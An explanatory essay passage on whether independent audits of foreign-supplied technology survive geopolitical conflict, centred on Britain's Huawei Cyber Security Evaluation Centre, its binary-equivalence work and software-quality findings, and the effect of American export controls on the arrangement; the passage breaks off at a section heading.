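# Whether technical audits of foreign-supplied systems can survive geopolitical conflict

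## What an audit of foreign equipment is, and how a conflict can end it

A technical audit, or inspection, is an examination of a product's hardware, software or production process by people who do not answer to its supplier. Governments ask for one when a foreign company supplies something the country would struggle to do without, such as the base stations of a telephone network or, more recently, the chips and models behind AI services. The fullest case on record is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England, which the Chinese company Huawei paid for and British security officials directed.

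Inspection of this kind depends on cooperation, often between countries that do not much trust each other. The question is what happens to it when their governments fall out, impose sanctions or go to war.

### Why a state buys from a rival, and what it fears

Hardly any country can design and build all the electronics in its own critical infrastructure, though *The Huawei and Snowden Questions*, a study from Norway's Simula Research Laboratory, observed that this would be the obvious way to avoid the risk of relying on foreign suppliers if it were practical (Lysne, 2018). So operators buy abroad, and at the time of the study, Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE held almost a quarter of the European market for telecommunications equipment. Excluding such a supplier also creates a security risk, because operators then depend on fewer companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre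 (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises operators, wanted two vendors in every 4G access network. When it proposed limits on suspect vendors, it weighed the danger they posed against the need for diverse supply (NCSC, 2020).

The fear comes from ordinary features of electronics. A buyer cannot see most of what a device can do, the maker keeps changing it through software updates, and the device is usually online, where the maker can reach it. Lysne's best-documented case of espionage through equipment is American. Papers that Edward Snowden gave to the press showed that the National Security Agency had altered Cisco routers and servers to send traffic back to it. There is no evidence that Cisco knew. In 2016 a security company found that software by the Chinese firm Adups was sending text messages, contact lists and call histories from Android phones to a server in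 China.

There is less evidence of sabotage. Syrian radar failed just before Israeli jets bombed a suspected nuclear site in 2007, and an alleged leak from an American defence contractor suggested that a European chip maker had built in a "kill switch", a hidden means of disabling equipment remotely, but nobody has proved it. Lysne also found no evidence that Huawei or ZTE had ever used their equipment against a customer.

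A state can also be harmed without any hidden code if spare parts and security updates stop coming. Continuity of supply is one of the NCSC's criteria for a high-risk vendor, its term for a supplier it restricts because of who controls the company as well as the quality of its products.

### What auditors can look at

The lightest form of access is to documents: designs, test records, and accounts of how the company develops and releases its software. These show what the supplier meant to build and whether it works in an orderly way, but the installed equipment may differ from the description. A visit to the factory or development site fills some of the gaps, because inspectors can watch the work and ask who is able to alter the code, though they see only what happens that day. The standard schemes for certifying quality also assume more trust than a suspicious government would have. The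 Common Criteria, the most widely used scheme in computer security, assumes that the developer and customer are working together against an outsider.

Auditors can read source code, the text that programmers write, to find careless programming and any hidden functions written into it. But machines run binary code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source. Lysne draws on a result from the 1980s to show that a tampered compiler can plant malicious instructions that appear nowhere in the source, without the developers knowing. Auditors therefore want binary equivalence, a demonstration that the software running in the network was built from the source code they read. Even then, if they rebuilt the software with the supplier's own compiler, a match would not expose a tampered compiler.

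The alternative is to read the compiled software directly, which engineers call reverse engineering. In 2018 Lysne thought the available tools were nowhere near able to handle whole systems. AI has since made this work much more feasible. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 19 programs written from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines and compiled into 262 versions, many with protections against analysis. The agents had to work out, for example, an unknown network protocol, or how to trigger behaviour in a game that normal play never reaches. In the public-facing tests, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the versions and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. GPT-6 Astra, tested internally at its provider with its cybersecurity safeguards off and no limit on spending, reached 99.2%, counting a version as solved if any of four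 attempts succeeded.

That last condition matters a good deal to an auditor, who has no known answers to check against. Spence and colleagues found that picking out the correct attempt was still difficult. The best result also came from a configuration that the public cannot use, so a government relying on it would depend on another supplier, possibly a foreign one.

A laboratory can take apart a hardware sample, but working out what logic the manufacturer actually put on a chip is hard. A clean sample also doesn't show that the next unit off the line is clean. A laboratory that had examined a Cisco router just as Cisco designed it would have learned nothing about the NSA's tampering with other routers.

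Testers can also run the equipment in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no damage, and try many inputs. But the test lasts a limited time, and the equipment may detect it. Volkswagen's diesel engines cut their emissions when their electronics detected monitoring, and on the road emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The cheating was discovered from the engines' behaviour, not by analysing the chip. Monitoring equipment in the live network avoids both problems, but any harm it does there is real, and an operator would discover a kill switch too late. Information theory also shows that a device can leak small amounts of data undetectably.

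Audits also face a mathematical limit, because no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it contains malicious functions. Better AI does not change that. An audit can provide assurance, meaning justified confidence that falls short of proof.

Inspection results can also become outdated, because an update can change a device that has already passed. The buyer therefore has to trust the supplier or keep checking for as long as the equipment stays in service. I think this is the main reason a political quarrel is so dangerous to an audit, since the auditors' access has to outlast the quarrel.

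### Telling a flaw from a backdoor

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. A backdoor is a hidden way in that someone put there on purpose. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, divide a backdoor into four parts: a source of input, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. In a router with a secret password fixed in its software, the login prompt is the source of input, the comparison with the secret password is the trigger, the code that then skips the normal checks is the payload, and control of the router is the privileged state.

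An innocent programming mistake can give an attacker the same access as a deliberate backdoor, and a developer who wants an excuse can plant a "mistake" on purpose. The difference is intention, and to establish it an analyst has to show that the developer knew about the flaw. The history of changes to the code or a comparison of successive versions may help, but often neither settles the question, and Thomas and Francillon leave such cases aside as social or political matters. A lawyer for Adups called the presence of its code on American phones a mistake. According to *Huawei and U.S. Law*, a report for the US Congress by Mulligan and Linebaugh (2021), Huawei denies that it builds backdoors for the Chinese government, senior American officials have asserted that Beijing could force it to, and outside analysts disagree about the security of its products.

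Auditors mostly report flaws, and governments judge whether those flaws were deliberate. A government can see the same flaw as carelessness when relations with the supplier's country are good and as preparation for an attack when they are bad.

### Who can end an audit

Up to three governments can affect an audit. The host state is the country that uses the equipment. The supplier's home state is the country whose laws bind the supplier. For example, one of the NCSC's concerns about Huawei was China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, under which Beijing could order the company to act against Britain. A third state neither supplies nor hosts the equipment but has sanctions that affect it.

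The supplier or its home state can end an audit by withdrawing access, either by closing the room where foreigners read the code or by forbidding the company to share it. A third state's sanctions can also block an audit. In July 2020 the NCSC judged that new American measures against Huawei would make oversight of its products much harder and "potentially impossible". The host state may stop wanting the audit, usually because it has decided to remove the equipment, which leaves nothing to inspect. People may also stop believing the results, at no identifiable date, and the laboratory may go on publishing reports long afterward.

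### Export controls and the Entity List

The sanctions that matter most here are export controls, laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. Many cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. American controls still apply after an item leaves the United States, including when a company ships it from one foreign country to another or passes it to a new user in the same country.

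The Entity List is the American government's register of foreign organisations to which nobody may send specified controlled items without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, started it in 1997 to keep goods away from programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing later widened to any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) make clear that an organisation can be listed without having broken the export rules. BIS most often starts by presuming that it will refuse a licence.

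None of this forbids engineers from inspecting a listed company's products, and even American firms may still deal with such a company, though BIS advises caution. The restrictions damage an audit by disrupting the product. ZTE reportedly had to suspend its main operations in 2018 when American restrictions cut off its chips. A supplier that survives such a cutoff has to redesign its products, and what the auditors learned about the old design may no longer apply. The United States can also restrict goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology, under its foreign direct product rule.

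The scope of these controls changes with diplomacy. A rule of September 2025 would extend the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed organisations. In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the rule until 10 January 2027, a date that matches the extended trade truce between the United States and China, as National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains. China, which has its own list, barred dual-use exports to 16 American entities in April 2025 and has now suspended the measure for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The two governments are therefore setting the terms of supply a couple of months at a time for telephone equipment that stays in service for years.

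### Chips, open models and remote models

AI reaches foreign customers in three forms, and they leave an auditor in very different positions.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* treats AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, as one of the most promising places to check what AI developers do. They are physical goods that inspectors can detect and count, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. When American chips are in China, both countries have worries. China worries about hidden switches in the chips, and the United States worries about where the chips end up. The United States is therefore interested in location verification, a technical check that a chip is in the country where it is supposed to be. American controls now also cover remote access to chips. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, which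 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes, advanced chips need a licence if they are for data centres that rent significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and test it. No government can recall the copies, so auditors can keep testing the model whatever happens between the governments involved. They still cannot read it as they would read source code. The UN board judged current techniques for understanding the inner workings of advanced models inadequate for reliably proving anything about them to another party.

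Other models run only on the supplier's computers and are used over the internet, so the supplier's home state can end access within hours. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested the safeguards of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, before its release in June 2026. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would switch off that model and its sibling, Mythos 5, for all customers.

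The stated fear was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Export control experts doubted that the law covered remote access. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, but Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it a new step to treat access to a model as an export. Britain had no quarrel with Washington over this, and its testers came under the order only because they were foreign.

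### What it means for an audit to survive

An audit can survive a conflict in three senses. It is still operating if inspectors have access and do their work, credible if the people who need its results believe them, and decisive if those results change what governments and operators do.

A conflict can stop an audit from deciding whether equipment stays in use, even if the audit continues and officials still trust its findings. Suppose a small country runs its railway signals on equipment from a larger neighbour, and its engineers read the supplier's code in a laboratory. The two countries expel each other's ambassadors. The laboratory stays open, the engineers find nothing alarming, and the transport ministry believes them. The cabinet orders the signals replaced anyway because it fears a harmful update that the laboratory would not catch in time.

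There are three positions on how to deal with this. Some would choose suppliers by country, because they think no inspection can make up for a hostile government's power over a company. Others would design inspections from the start to keep working when sanctions take effect or the supplier stops helping. A third group thinks governments should first agree on inspection, so that auditors' access depends on a commitment between states rather than on a company's goodwill.

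## How Britain inspected Huawei's equipment

Britain began inspecting Huawei's equipment after it was already in the country's network. In 2003 the telephone company BT started a £10 billion upgrade and told government officials that Huawei was interested in supplying part of it. BT signed a contract in 2005 and began installing the equipment in January 2007. Officials did not inform ministers until 2006, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies for Parliament. The Cabinet Office first told the committee that the government had no power to block the contract. It later acknowledged that the government did have the power, but that officials had thought the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences of using it would be too serious.

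That left the government looking for a way to manage the risks of using the equipment. In early 2008 the Security Service, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, told the committee that the Chinese state could in theory use flaws in Huawei's products to get into BT's network. Other government analysts had warned that such an attack would be very difficult to detect or prevent. Officials negotiated with Huawei, and in 2010 they agreed arrangements to manage the risk. HCSEC, which opened that November, was one of the most important.

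Huawei had a commercial reason to agree to inspection, because it was trying to win contracts in countries that distrusted it. The Intelligence and Security Committee thought Huawei valued Britain as a "friendly face". By the end of 2012, Australia had kept Huawei out of its national broadband network and a committee of the US Congress had published a scathing report on it. British inspectors' access therefore probably depended in part on Huawei's hope that a good record in Britain would help it sell elsewhere.

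### Inspectors on Huawei's payroll

Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, although their primary obligation was to meet GCHQ's requirements. Critics disliked this arrangement most. The Intelligence and Security Committee examined it in 2012 and published its findings in June 2013. ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Fears over BT and Chinese Kit* (2013) quotes the committee's worry that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The committee also complained that the centre was only approaching full functionality seven years after the BT contract, a criticism ministers answered in the UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (2013). It wanted GCHQ to employ the staff, or at least to have stronger oversight and more say in choosing them.

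The government asked Kim Darroch, the prime minister's National Security Adviser, to look into it. His report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), recommended that the staff remain Huawei employees. Huawei's products contained parts and software from hundreds of other companies, with which it had signed non-disclosure agreements. Huawei's own employees could examine everything, but the agreements would have restricted government inspectors. Darroch also saw a risk that taxpayers would become liable for losses if GCHQ put itself between Huawei and its customers.

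The argument about access was good, and Darroch found that Huawei cooperated fully after some early problems. But the choice also tied the centre's legal position to Huawei's. When the United States put Huawei's British company on the Entity List in 2019, the listing covered HCSEC too.

Darroch did accept that oversight was too informal. On his recommendation GCHQ took the lead in appointing HCSEC's senior staff, and in early 2014 the government created an Oversight Board. Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, chaired it, and Ryan Ding, a director of Huawei's parent company, was his deputy. Most of the other members were officials, a few more came from Huawei, and two executives from BT and Vodafone served as advisers. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final decision if members disagreed. Its main task was to report each year to the National Security Adviser on whether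 HCSEC was competent and independent, and it commissioned a yearly audit of HCSEC's independence from the accountants Ernst & Young. All the members, including Huawei's executives, agreed to even the harshest of the Board's reports.

Staff at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) had to be British nationals with Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services need. The first managing director had spent 40 years at GCHQ. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) reports that few people had the technical skills, could pass the vetting and were willing to work in Banbury. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications and hired eight people. Its staff grew from 25 at the end of 2014 to 39 at the end of 2019.

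### From choosing a product to checking the repair

HCSEC could not examine everything Huawei sold in Britain at once, so each year it agreed a programme of work with the operators and GCHQ (later the NCSC), which had the final say. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016) gives the fullest account of how they set priorities. They rated how much damage a security flaw in each type of equipment could do, based on how widely operators used the equipment and how sensitive the information passing through it was. They also rated how likely an attacker was to exploit a flaw, based on how easily an attacker could reach the equipment. The scheme used no assumptions about Huawei or China and could have applied to any supplier. Radio access equipment, which connects mobile phones to the network, was rated a significant risk and received a proportionate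 share of the work.

Most Board members did not see the full programme, because a request to test a particular product revealed what the operator planned to launch. The NCSC wanted HCSEC to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years, and on average it did.

HCSEC then asked Huawei for the source code and the hardware. Huawei's headquarters aimed to deliver hardware within 12 weeks but sometimes missed that target. HCSEC allowed for delays in its schedule, and late deliveries seldom held up its work.

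HCSEC then carried out one of two kinds of evaluation. In a product evaluation, analysts tested a piece of equipment by itself. They used automated tools to scan the code, send malformed data to the equipment and check it against the security settings Huawei had declared. This suited updates to products they had already examined, as well as equipment an attacker could not easily reach. In a solution evaluation, they imitated an operator's network, using the operator's real settings where possible, and looked for ways to attack it. They chose where to start based on earlier flaws and what they knew of the network, and changed direction as they learned more. Solution evaluations took much longer, and HCSEC generally completed three to five a year. The number of product evaluations rose from five in 2014 to 42 in 2019.

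When analysts found a flaw, they assessed its impact and told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If the flaw was serious enough to matter to the whole country, HCSEC could delay sending Huawei the details so that operators could protect themselves first. It delayed sending them in 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. Huawei was therefore paying people who sometimes delayed giving its own engineers details of flaws, and it was letting a foreign intelligence agency learn about weaknesses in products it sold in 140 countries.

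A team in Shenzhen handled the repairs and warned other British operators that used the same equipment. HCSEC tracked each flaw across later versions to check whether it was gone. This was difficult because a small change in the version number did not always mean a small change in the code. Some serious flaws that HCSEC had reported reappeared in newer versions.

HCSEC had no veto over what operators installed. It gave them its results, which they were supposed to consider when managing their own risks. One operator went ahead with a Huawei text-messaging system despite the problems HCSEC had found. Nobody disputed the findings, but the operator expected to move to the next version, which HCSEC would evaluate. More than a year later, it had still not upgraded, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*.

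### Why reading the source code was not enough

The British plan always included a test of binary equivalence, which means that the software in the network matches the audited source code. Suppose an analyst in Banbury finds a flaw in the source code of a base station. Huawei corrects it and sends the new source code, and the analyst confirms that the flaw is gone. But a mast in Leeds runs binary code that Huawei compiled in China. Unless someone can show that this binary came from the corrected source, the analyst can't tell whether the equipment in Leeds still has the flaw.

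To test for equivalence, HCSEC needed every source file for the product and the compiler, other tools, scripts and settings that Huawei used to build it. It would then build the product itself and compare the result with the version Huawei released to customers. Engineers had to be able to explain any differences, but the two versions did not have to match bit for bit, because a build may, for example, record the time it ran.

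HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed, because it did not have all the code. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide everything, and by the end of 2017 it had sent all the code again. Every new package was larger than the one it replaced. HCSEC's analysts had therefore been reading incomplete code for about six years. During much of that time the Board was advising the government that their work provided enough assurance.

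Huawei's engineers could not reliably get the same result when they built the same product twice, so having all the code did not solve the problem. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* gives the reasons HCSEC found. The virtual machines on which Huawei built its software still held leftovers from earlier builds. Some tools were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and some could produce different output from the same input. Components with the same version number differed significantly. HCSEC had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings.

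By early 2018 HCSEC and Huawei could build one product, a piece of broadband equipment, repeatably. British operators could not install that version because it depended on versions of other software that their networks did not have. A year later the HCSEC Oversight Board was unsure whether the programme was worth continuing while the build process remained so poor. During 2019, however, HCSEC verified equivalence for eight product builds. Huawei promised that from December 2020 it would provide equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain. The NCSC still doubted that this would last, since Huawei was achieving equivalence through a special project for Britain instead of through its normal software development.

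The amount of work was also a problem. In 2019, four British operators were using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and HCSEC had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five belonged to a single global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so HCSEC could not rely on tests done abroad.

Even a perfect match would have shown only where the binary came from, and the source code could still have been full of mistakes. HCSEC was also trying to reproduce Huawei's own build environment, so a match could not have ruled out the tampered compiler that Lysne described.

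However, some of HCSEC's results did not depend on equivalence. When analysts attacked running equipment or scanned its binary code, they were examining the software it actually ran. This work produced much of the most damaging evidence against Huawei's engineering.

### The "limited assurance" verdict

Up to 2017, the HCSEC Oversight Board advised the National Security Adviser that HCSEC had provided assurance that any risks from Huawei were "sufficiently mitigated". Its 2017 report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, reached this conclusion although the Board already knew about the incomplete code and the builds that nobody could repeat. In July 2018 the Board offered only limited assurance that Britain had dealt with all the risks to national security.

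It had two main reasons: the missing link between source and binary, and an operating system that Huawei had bought from another company and used in many of its circuit boards. The supplier's existing long-term support would end in 2020, but Huawei planned to keep some of the products in service much longer. The operating system was also an old design in which all programs share the same memory, so an attacker who broke into one could take over the rest.

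The new verdict was about Huawei's engineering, and the NCSC still considered HCSEC's own work world-class. Even limited assurance was possible only because HCSEC had found so many of the defects that the NCSC understood them fairly well. The NCSC thought that in an emergency it could tell Huawei what to repair in equipment already in Britain, but it had much less confidence about new products.

Two of the most important discoveries came from visits to China. The NCSC noticed the problem with the operating system on a trip to Shenzhen in September 2017. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, its experts asked how Huawei kept track of software components, using OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, as an example. Huawei's engineers searched their live development database while the visitors watched. The search showed that Huawei let its developers use an unmanageable number of versions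 of OpenSSL, including some with known flaws. Inspectors could not have run that search from Banbury, and such visits need the cooperation of the company and its home country.

HCSEC then compared two versions of Huawei's 4G base station to see whether the company's improvements were working. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies. The newer one had six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

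The analysts also counted how often the base station's software called unsafe memory functions, which copy data without checking that there is room for it. An attacker who sends too much data may be able to overwrite adjacent memory. Huawei's rules had told developers since 2013 to write secure code. On one circuit board that handled data from outside the network, unsafe versions made up about 11% of direct calls to one common family of copying functions, 22% for a family that copies text, and 9% for one that formats text. These counts came from the binary, so the unsafe calls were certainly in the product.

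Worse, in parts of the source code, developers had defined a function with "safe" in its name that called the unsafe version and dropped the size check. An auditor who looked only for the safe name would have missed the problem. The HCSEC Oversight Board thought that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". That would be deliberate concealment, though the likely motive was to satisfy the company's coding rules without doing the work.

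HCSEC completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred flaws and other issues to operators. The Board asked Huawei for a plan to repair the 4G base station and rejected the one it received. It gave the company another four weeks but saw no substantive progress. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it developed software. The NCSC called this a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified.

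The Board argued that such discoveries proved the arrangement was working properly. This is partly right, because nobody outside Huawei would otherwise have known about most of these defects. But the incomplete code had gone uncorrected for years, and the arrangement had produced favourable verdicts during that time.

### Broadband flaws and old circuit boards

In 2019 HCSEC found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-access products, which connect homes and offices to the broadband network. The flaws were in badly written code that processed data from users, and they were more dangerous because the old operating system lacked modern defences. Operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board called extraordinary action to protect their networks.

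Huawei patched the flaws on time, but in doing so it added a command that could switch off the product's additional layers of protection. The NCSC took this as a sign of "a complete lack of security awareness". It also told Huawei to rewrite the code completely and redesign the product's security. Huawei updated a large part of the code but did not fully rewrite it. During 2020 it rewrote more, HCSEC examined the new code, and the Board was satisfied that the flaws from 2019 were gone.

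HCSEC reported significantly more flaws in 2019 than in 2018. The NCSC attributed the increase to HCSEC's growing skill and to a few very poor components, and did not think Huawei's products had become worse. The number of flaws an audit finds depends on the auditors as well as the product, so the yearly totals are a poor measure of whether Huawei was improving. Comparing two versions of the same product, as HCSEC did with the 4G base station, is more informative.

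Replacing the old operating system was slow. Repairs in the networks began 18 months after the NCSC identified the problem, and engineers often had to visit equipment spread across the country. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that the companies updated or replaced a further 35% during 2020 and that another 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25% still in use and under support. Huawei and the operators had therefore updated or replaced just over half of the boards, although only a quarter remained to be repaired.

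The pandemic limited HCSEC's output in 2020, because analysts could do their most sensitive work only inside the secure building. With 39 staff, the centre produced 30 reports: 24 product evaluations, five solution evaluations and one study of software quality. The HCSEC Oversight Board again recorded eight builds that met binary equivalence. Huawei repaired all the flaws HCSEC reported that year but continued to make new ones, and the Board found no overall improvement towards the software quality the NCSC expected.

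### What the inspectors concluded about China

The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering. It did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them, and the Board repeated this in its 2019 and 2020 reports. The UK National Security Adviser had come to a similar view in 2013, when genuine design weaknesses or coding errors could explain every flaw HCSEC had found. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had used the flaws described in the 2020 report against a British network.

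This did not clear Huawei, because the NCSC was explaining only the defects that HCSEC had found, and it thought there were very likely more in products that HCSEC had not examined. It also had little of the evidence that would have revealed a deliberate flaw. The NCSC expected Huawei to be able to trace binaries to the code and the people who wrote it, but for years Huawei's records were too disorderly. A deliberate mistake would also have been very hard to recognise among hundreds of careless ones.

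The Chinese state would not have needed a backdoor either, because anyone who knew about the ordinary flaws and could reach the equipment might have been able to read users' traffic or disable part of a network. The operators' network controls made this harder for any attacker, but a company that Beijing could order to help would have known its own products better than most attackers.

The findings also did not show that Huawei was acting as an agent of the Chinese government. They contained no evidence of an order from Beijing, and the mistakes were common ones, such as default passwords, weak encryption and missing size checks. The Board's remit covered only Huawei, so an operator thinking of replacing Huawei's equipment with a competitor's could not tell from HCSEC's work whether the competitor's code was any better.

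## What American sanctions did to the British arrangement

In January 2020 the British government already knew most of what HCSEC had learned about Huawei's engineering. It still advised operators that they could use the company's equipment in the outer parts of their 5G networks, up to a limit of 35%. Six months later it announced that they would have to stop buying Huawei equipment for 5G by the end of the year and remove all of it from those networks by the end of 2027. Between the two decisions, the United States had changed one of its export rules and many British politicians had turned against Huawei, but HCSEC had not found a backdoor.

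### The listing Britain could live with

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. A few days later the Commerce Department issued a Temporary General License, a short-term permission for some kinds of network maintenance. The NCSC explained why the 2019 listing did limited damage in Britain in an analysis of the sanctions published in July 2020.

American export law mostly did not apply to a foreign-made product unless controlled American content made up more than 25% of it. Huawei concluded that many of its components and finished products were below that threshold. It also told the NCSC and the operators that it had expected the listing and stockpiled the parts it would lose. The stock gave it time to redesign products around other components, often from HiSilicon, its own chip-design subsidiary. HiSilicon designed its chips with American and British technology, but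 it already had that technology and didn't need new supplies of it.

The listing made the auditors' work harder. The NCSC had to establish whether it could vouch for the modified products, and it knew that Washington could reinterpret, tighten or drop the listing without warning. But by December 2019 HCSEC's analysts had started examining the modifications, and the NCSC's first impression was that they could handle the work, so it advised in January 2020 that Britain could still manage the risk from Huawei's access equipment.

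### From American content to American tools

On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department amended its foreign direct product rule, which had existed in some form for decades. The rule depends on how a product was made, whereas the 25% threshold depends on how much American content it contains. American law can apply to a product that has never entered the United States if the product, or the equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software.

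The NCSC summarised the amendment as two new restrictions. The first required a licence to transfer to a listed Huawei company anything that Huawei had produced or developed and that was a direct product of controlled American technology or software. The second required a licence to deliver any product that Huawei had helped to design, if the machines that made it were direct products of such technology or software. The Commerce Department's main target was Huawei's supply of chips.

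Suppose a contract manufacturer in Asia assembles a circuit board for Huawei that costs $1,000, of which $200 pays for controlled American parts. The American share is 20%, so in 2019 the manufacturer could deliver the board without a licence. The board needs a chip that HiSilicon designed and a factory outside the United States makes. The chip has no American parts, but the factory uses American machines, so from 2020 the factory needs an American licence to deliver the chip to Huawei. This rule sets no minimum American share, so a board with 1% American content would face the same problem.

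The rule covered even chips that HiSilicon had designed years earlier with American software. Factories could keep making them only if production had begun before 15 May, although some deliveries could continue until mid-September. Huawei had got around the 2019 sanctions by designing its own chips. It could still design them, but could no longer get anyone to make them. The NCSC also noted that the rule did not clearly define "direct product". American technology is so common in the industry that probably every Huawei supplier worldwide would have to work out whether the rule applied to it.

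HCSEC, the audit centre, was part of Huawei's British company, so it was on the Entity List itself. In the example, HiSilicon's engineers drew the chip with American design software, which makes the design files a direct product too. If headquarters sends those files to HCSEC in Banbury, it is transferring them to a listed company. As the NCSC understood the rule, Huawei could no longer send HCSEC the affected equipment or details such as designs and binaries. Without them, the British strategy for managing Huawei was "not viable".

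One American complaint about Huawei was that nobody could be sure what was in its equipment, yet an American rule was now stopping Huawei from showing that equipment to inspectors who worked for British intelligence.

### What Huawei could do next

The NCSC expected Huawei's supplies to suffer within three to twelve months, depending on how many processors the company had in stock, which the NCSC did not know. Huawei offered to set aside enough equipment and spares for two British operators to keep building for five years. The NCSC considered four possibilities for what Huawei would sell after the old stock ran out.

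Huawei said it would not break American law, and the NCSC was clear that the British government and industry would not accept a breach. Washington might also respond to one with a denial order, a harsher measure it had used against ZTE. Such an order could stop Huawei from supporting equipment already in British networks.

The NCSC thought the United States was unlikely to withdraw or soften the sanctions, and it did not expect the Commerce Department to license Huawei's key components. It predicted that if the rule failed to hurt Huawei, the Americans would keep amending it until it did.

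Huawei could redesign its products around general-purpose processors from other companies. Engineers normally choose the hardware at the beginning, and the NCSC considered fitting new chips into old designs "fraught with risk", especially for a company with Huawei's record in software. By 2020 HCSEC's analysts knew a good deal about the software in the base station on the mast in Leeds, such as which flawed libraries it contained and where developers had skipped the size checks. If Huawei puts in a different processor, its engineers have to rewrite the code that controls the hardware, probably with a different compiler. The analysts then have to test which of their old findings still apply. They also have to start again on binary equivalence, which HCSEC had only just achieved for eight builds.

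The NCSC warned that the Americans could easily close this route as well. The Commerce Department did so about five weeks later, on 17 August 2020, by extending the rule to chips that Huawei had no part in designing.

Huawei or a partner could also make chips without American technology or tools. The NCSC called this "a truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades. If Huawei managed it in a hurry, the quality problems HCSEC had been reporting would probably get much worse. HCSEC would have to examine the new design software and factory tools as well as the products, with a staff it was already struggling to expand. It would examine fewer products and might never gain confidence in any of them.

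These were forecasts about equipment that did not exist yet, and the estimate of decades now looks too long. In 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China, though the factory still used foreign machines. The worry about auditing was still reasonable. HCSEC's analysts could have attacked the new equipment as they had the old, and found flaws, but they would have lost years of knowledge about how Huawei built its products. The NCSC's limited assurance had depended on that knowledge.

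### Why fibre got different treatment

If security had been the only concern, the NCSC would have advised operators not to use any of the redesigned equipment, but there were few other suppliers. British mobile networks bought their access equipment from Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei, so without Huawei they would have two suppliers. Fibre broadband networks had only Nokia and Huawei. Openreach, which runs most of Britain's broadband lines, had announced the American company Adtran as a third supplier, but Adtran needed time to expand.

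The NCSC therefore advised operators not to use redesigned 5G equipment, but was prepared to allow redesigned fibre equipment for a short transitional period. HCSEC would concentrate on the fibre products, because a short list gave it the best chance of success. The NCSC warned operators that HCSEC might still fail, which would delay their building programmes. In effect, Britain was willing to accept weaker assurance where it had fewer alternatives.

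The design of equipment that Huawei had made before the rule had not changed, so HCSEC could go on examining it. The NCSC's strategy still covered this equipment, including 5G equipment that operators were about to install. The NCSC considered removing all Huawei equipment from Britain's fixed and mobile networks but decided that this would be far riskier than keeping it. Replacing so much of the network quickly would be "perilous" and would leave operators almost no capacity to deal with other cyber threats, which the NCSC thought were more serious.

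The NCSC also worried that, although the 2020 rule did not affect maintenance of existing equipment, a later one might. The NCSC advised the few operators that paid Huawei to run parts of their networks to plan for changing contractors at short notice. It also recommended that Britain build up its own ability to fix Huawei equipment, in case the company temporarily could not.

On 14 July 2020 Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for telecommunications, told the House of Commons that the government would ban operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and require them to remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The ban on buying went somewhat beyond the NCSC's analysis, and the removal requirement went well beyond it, since the NCSC had accepted that existing 5G equipment could stay.

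### A new company for the same auditors

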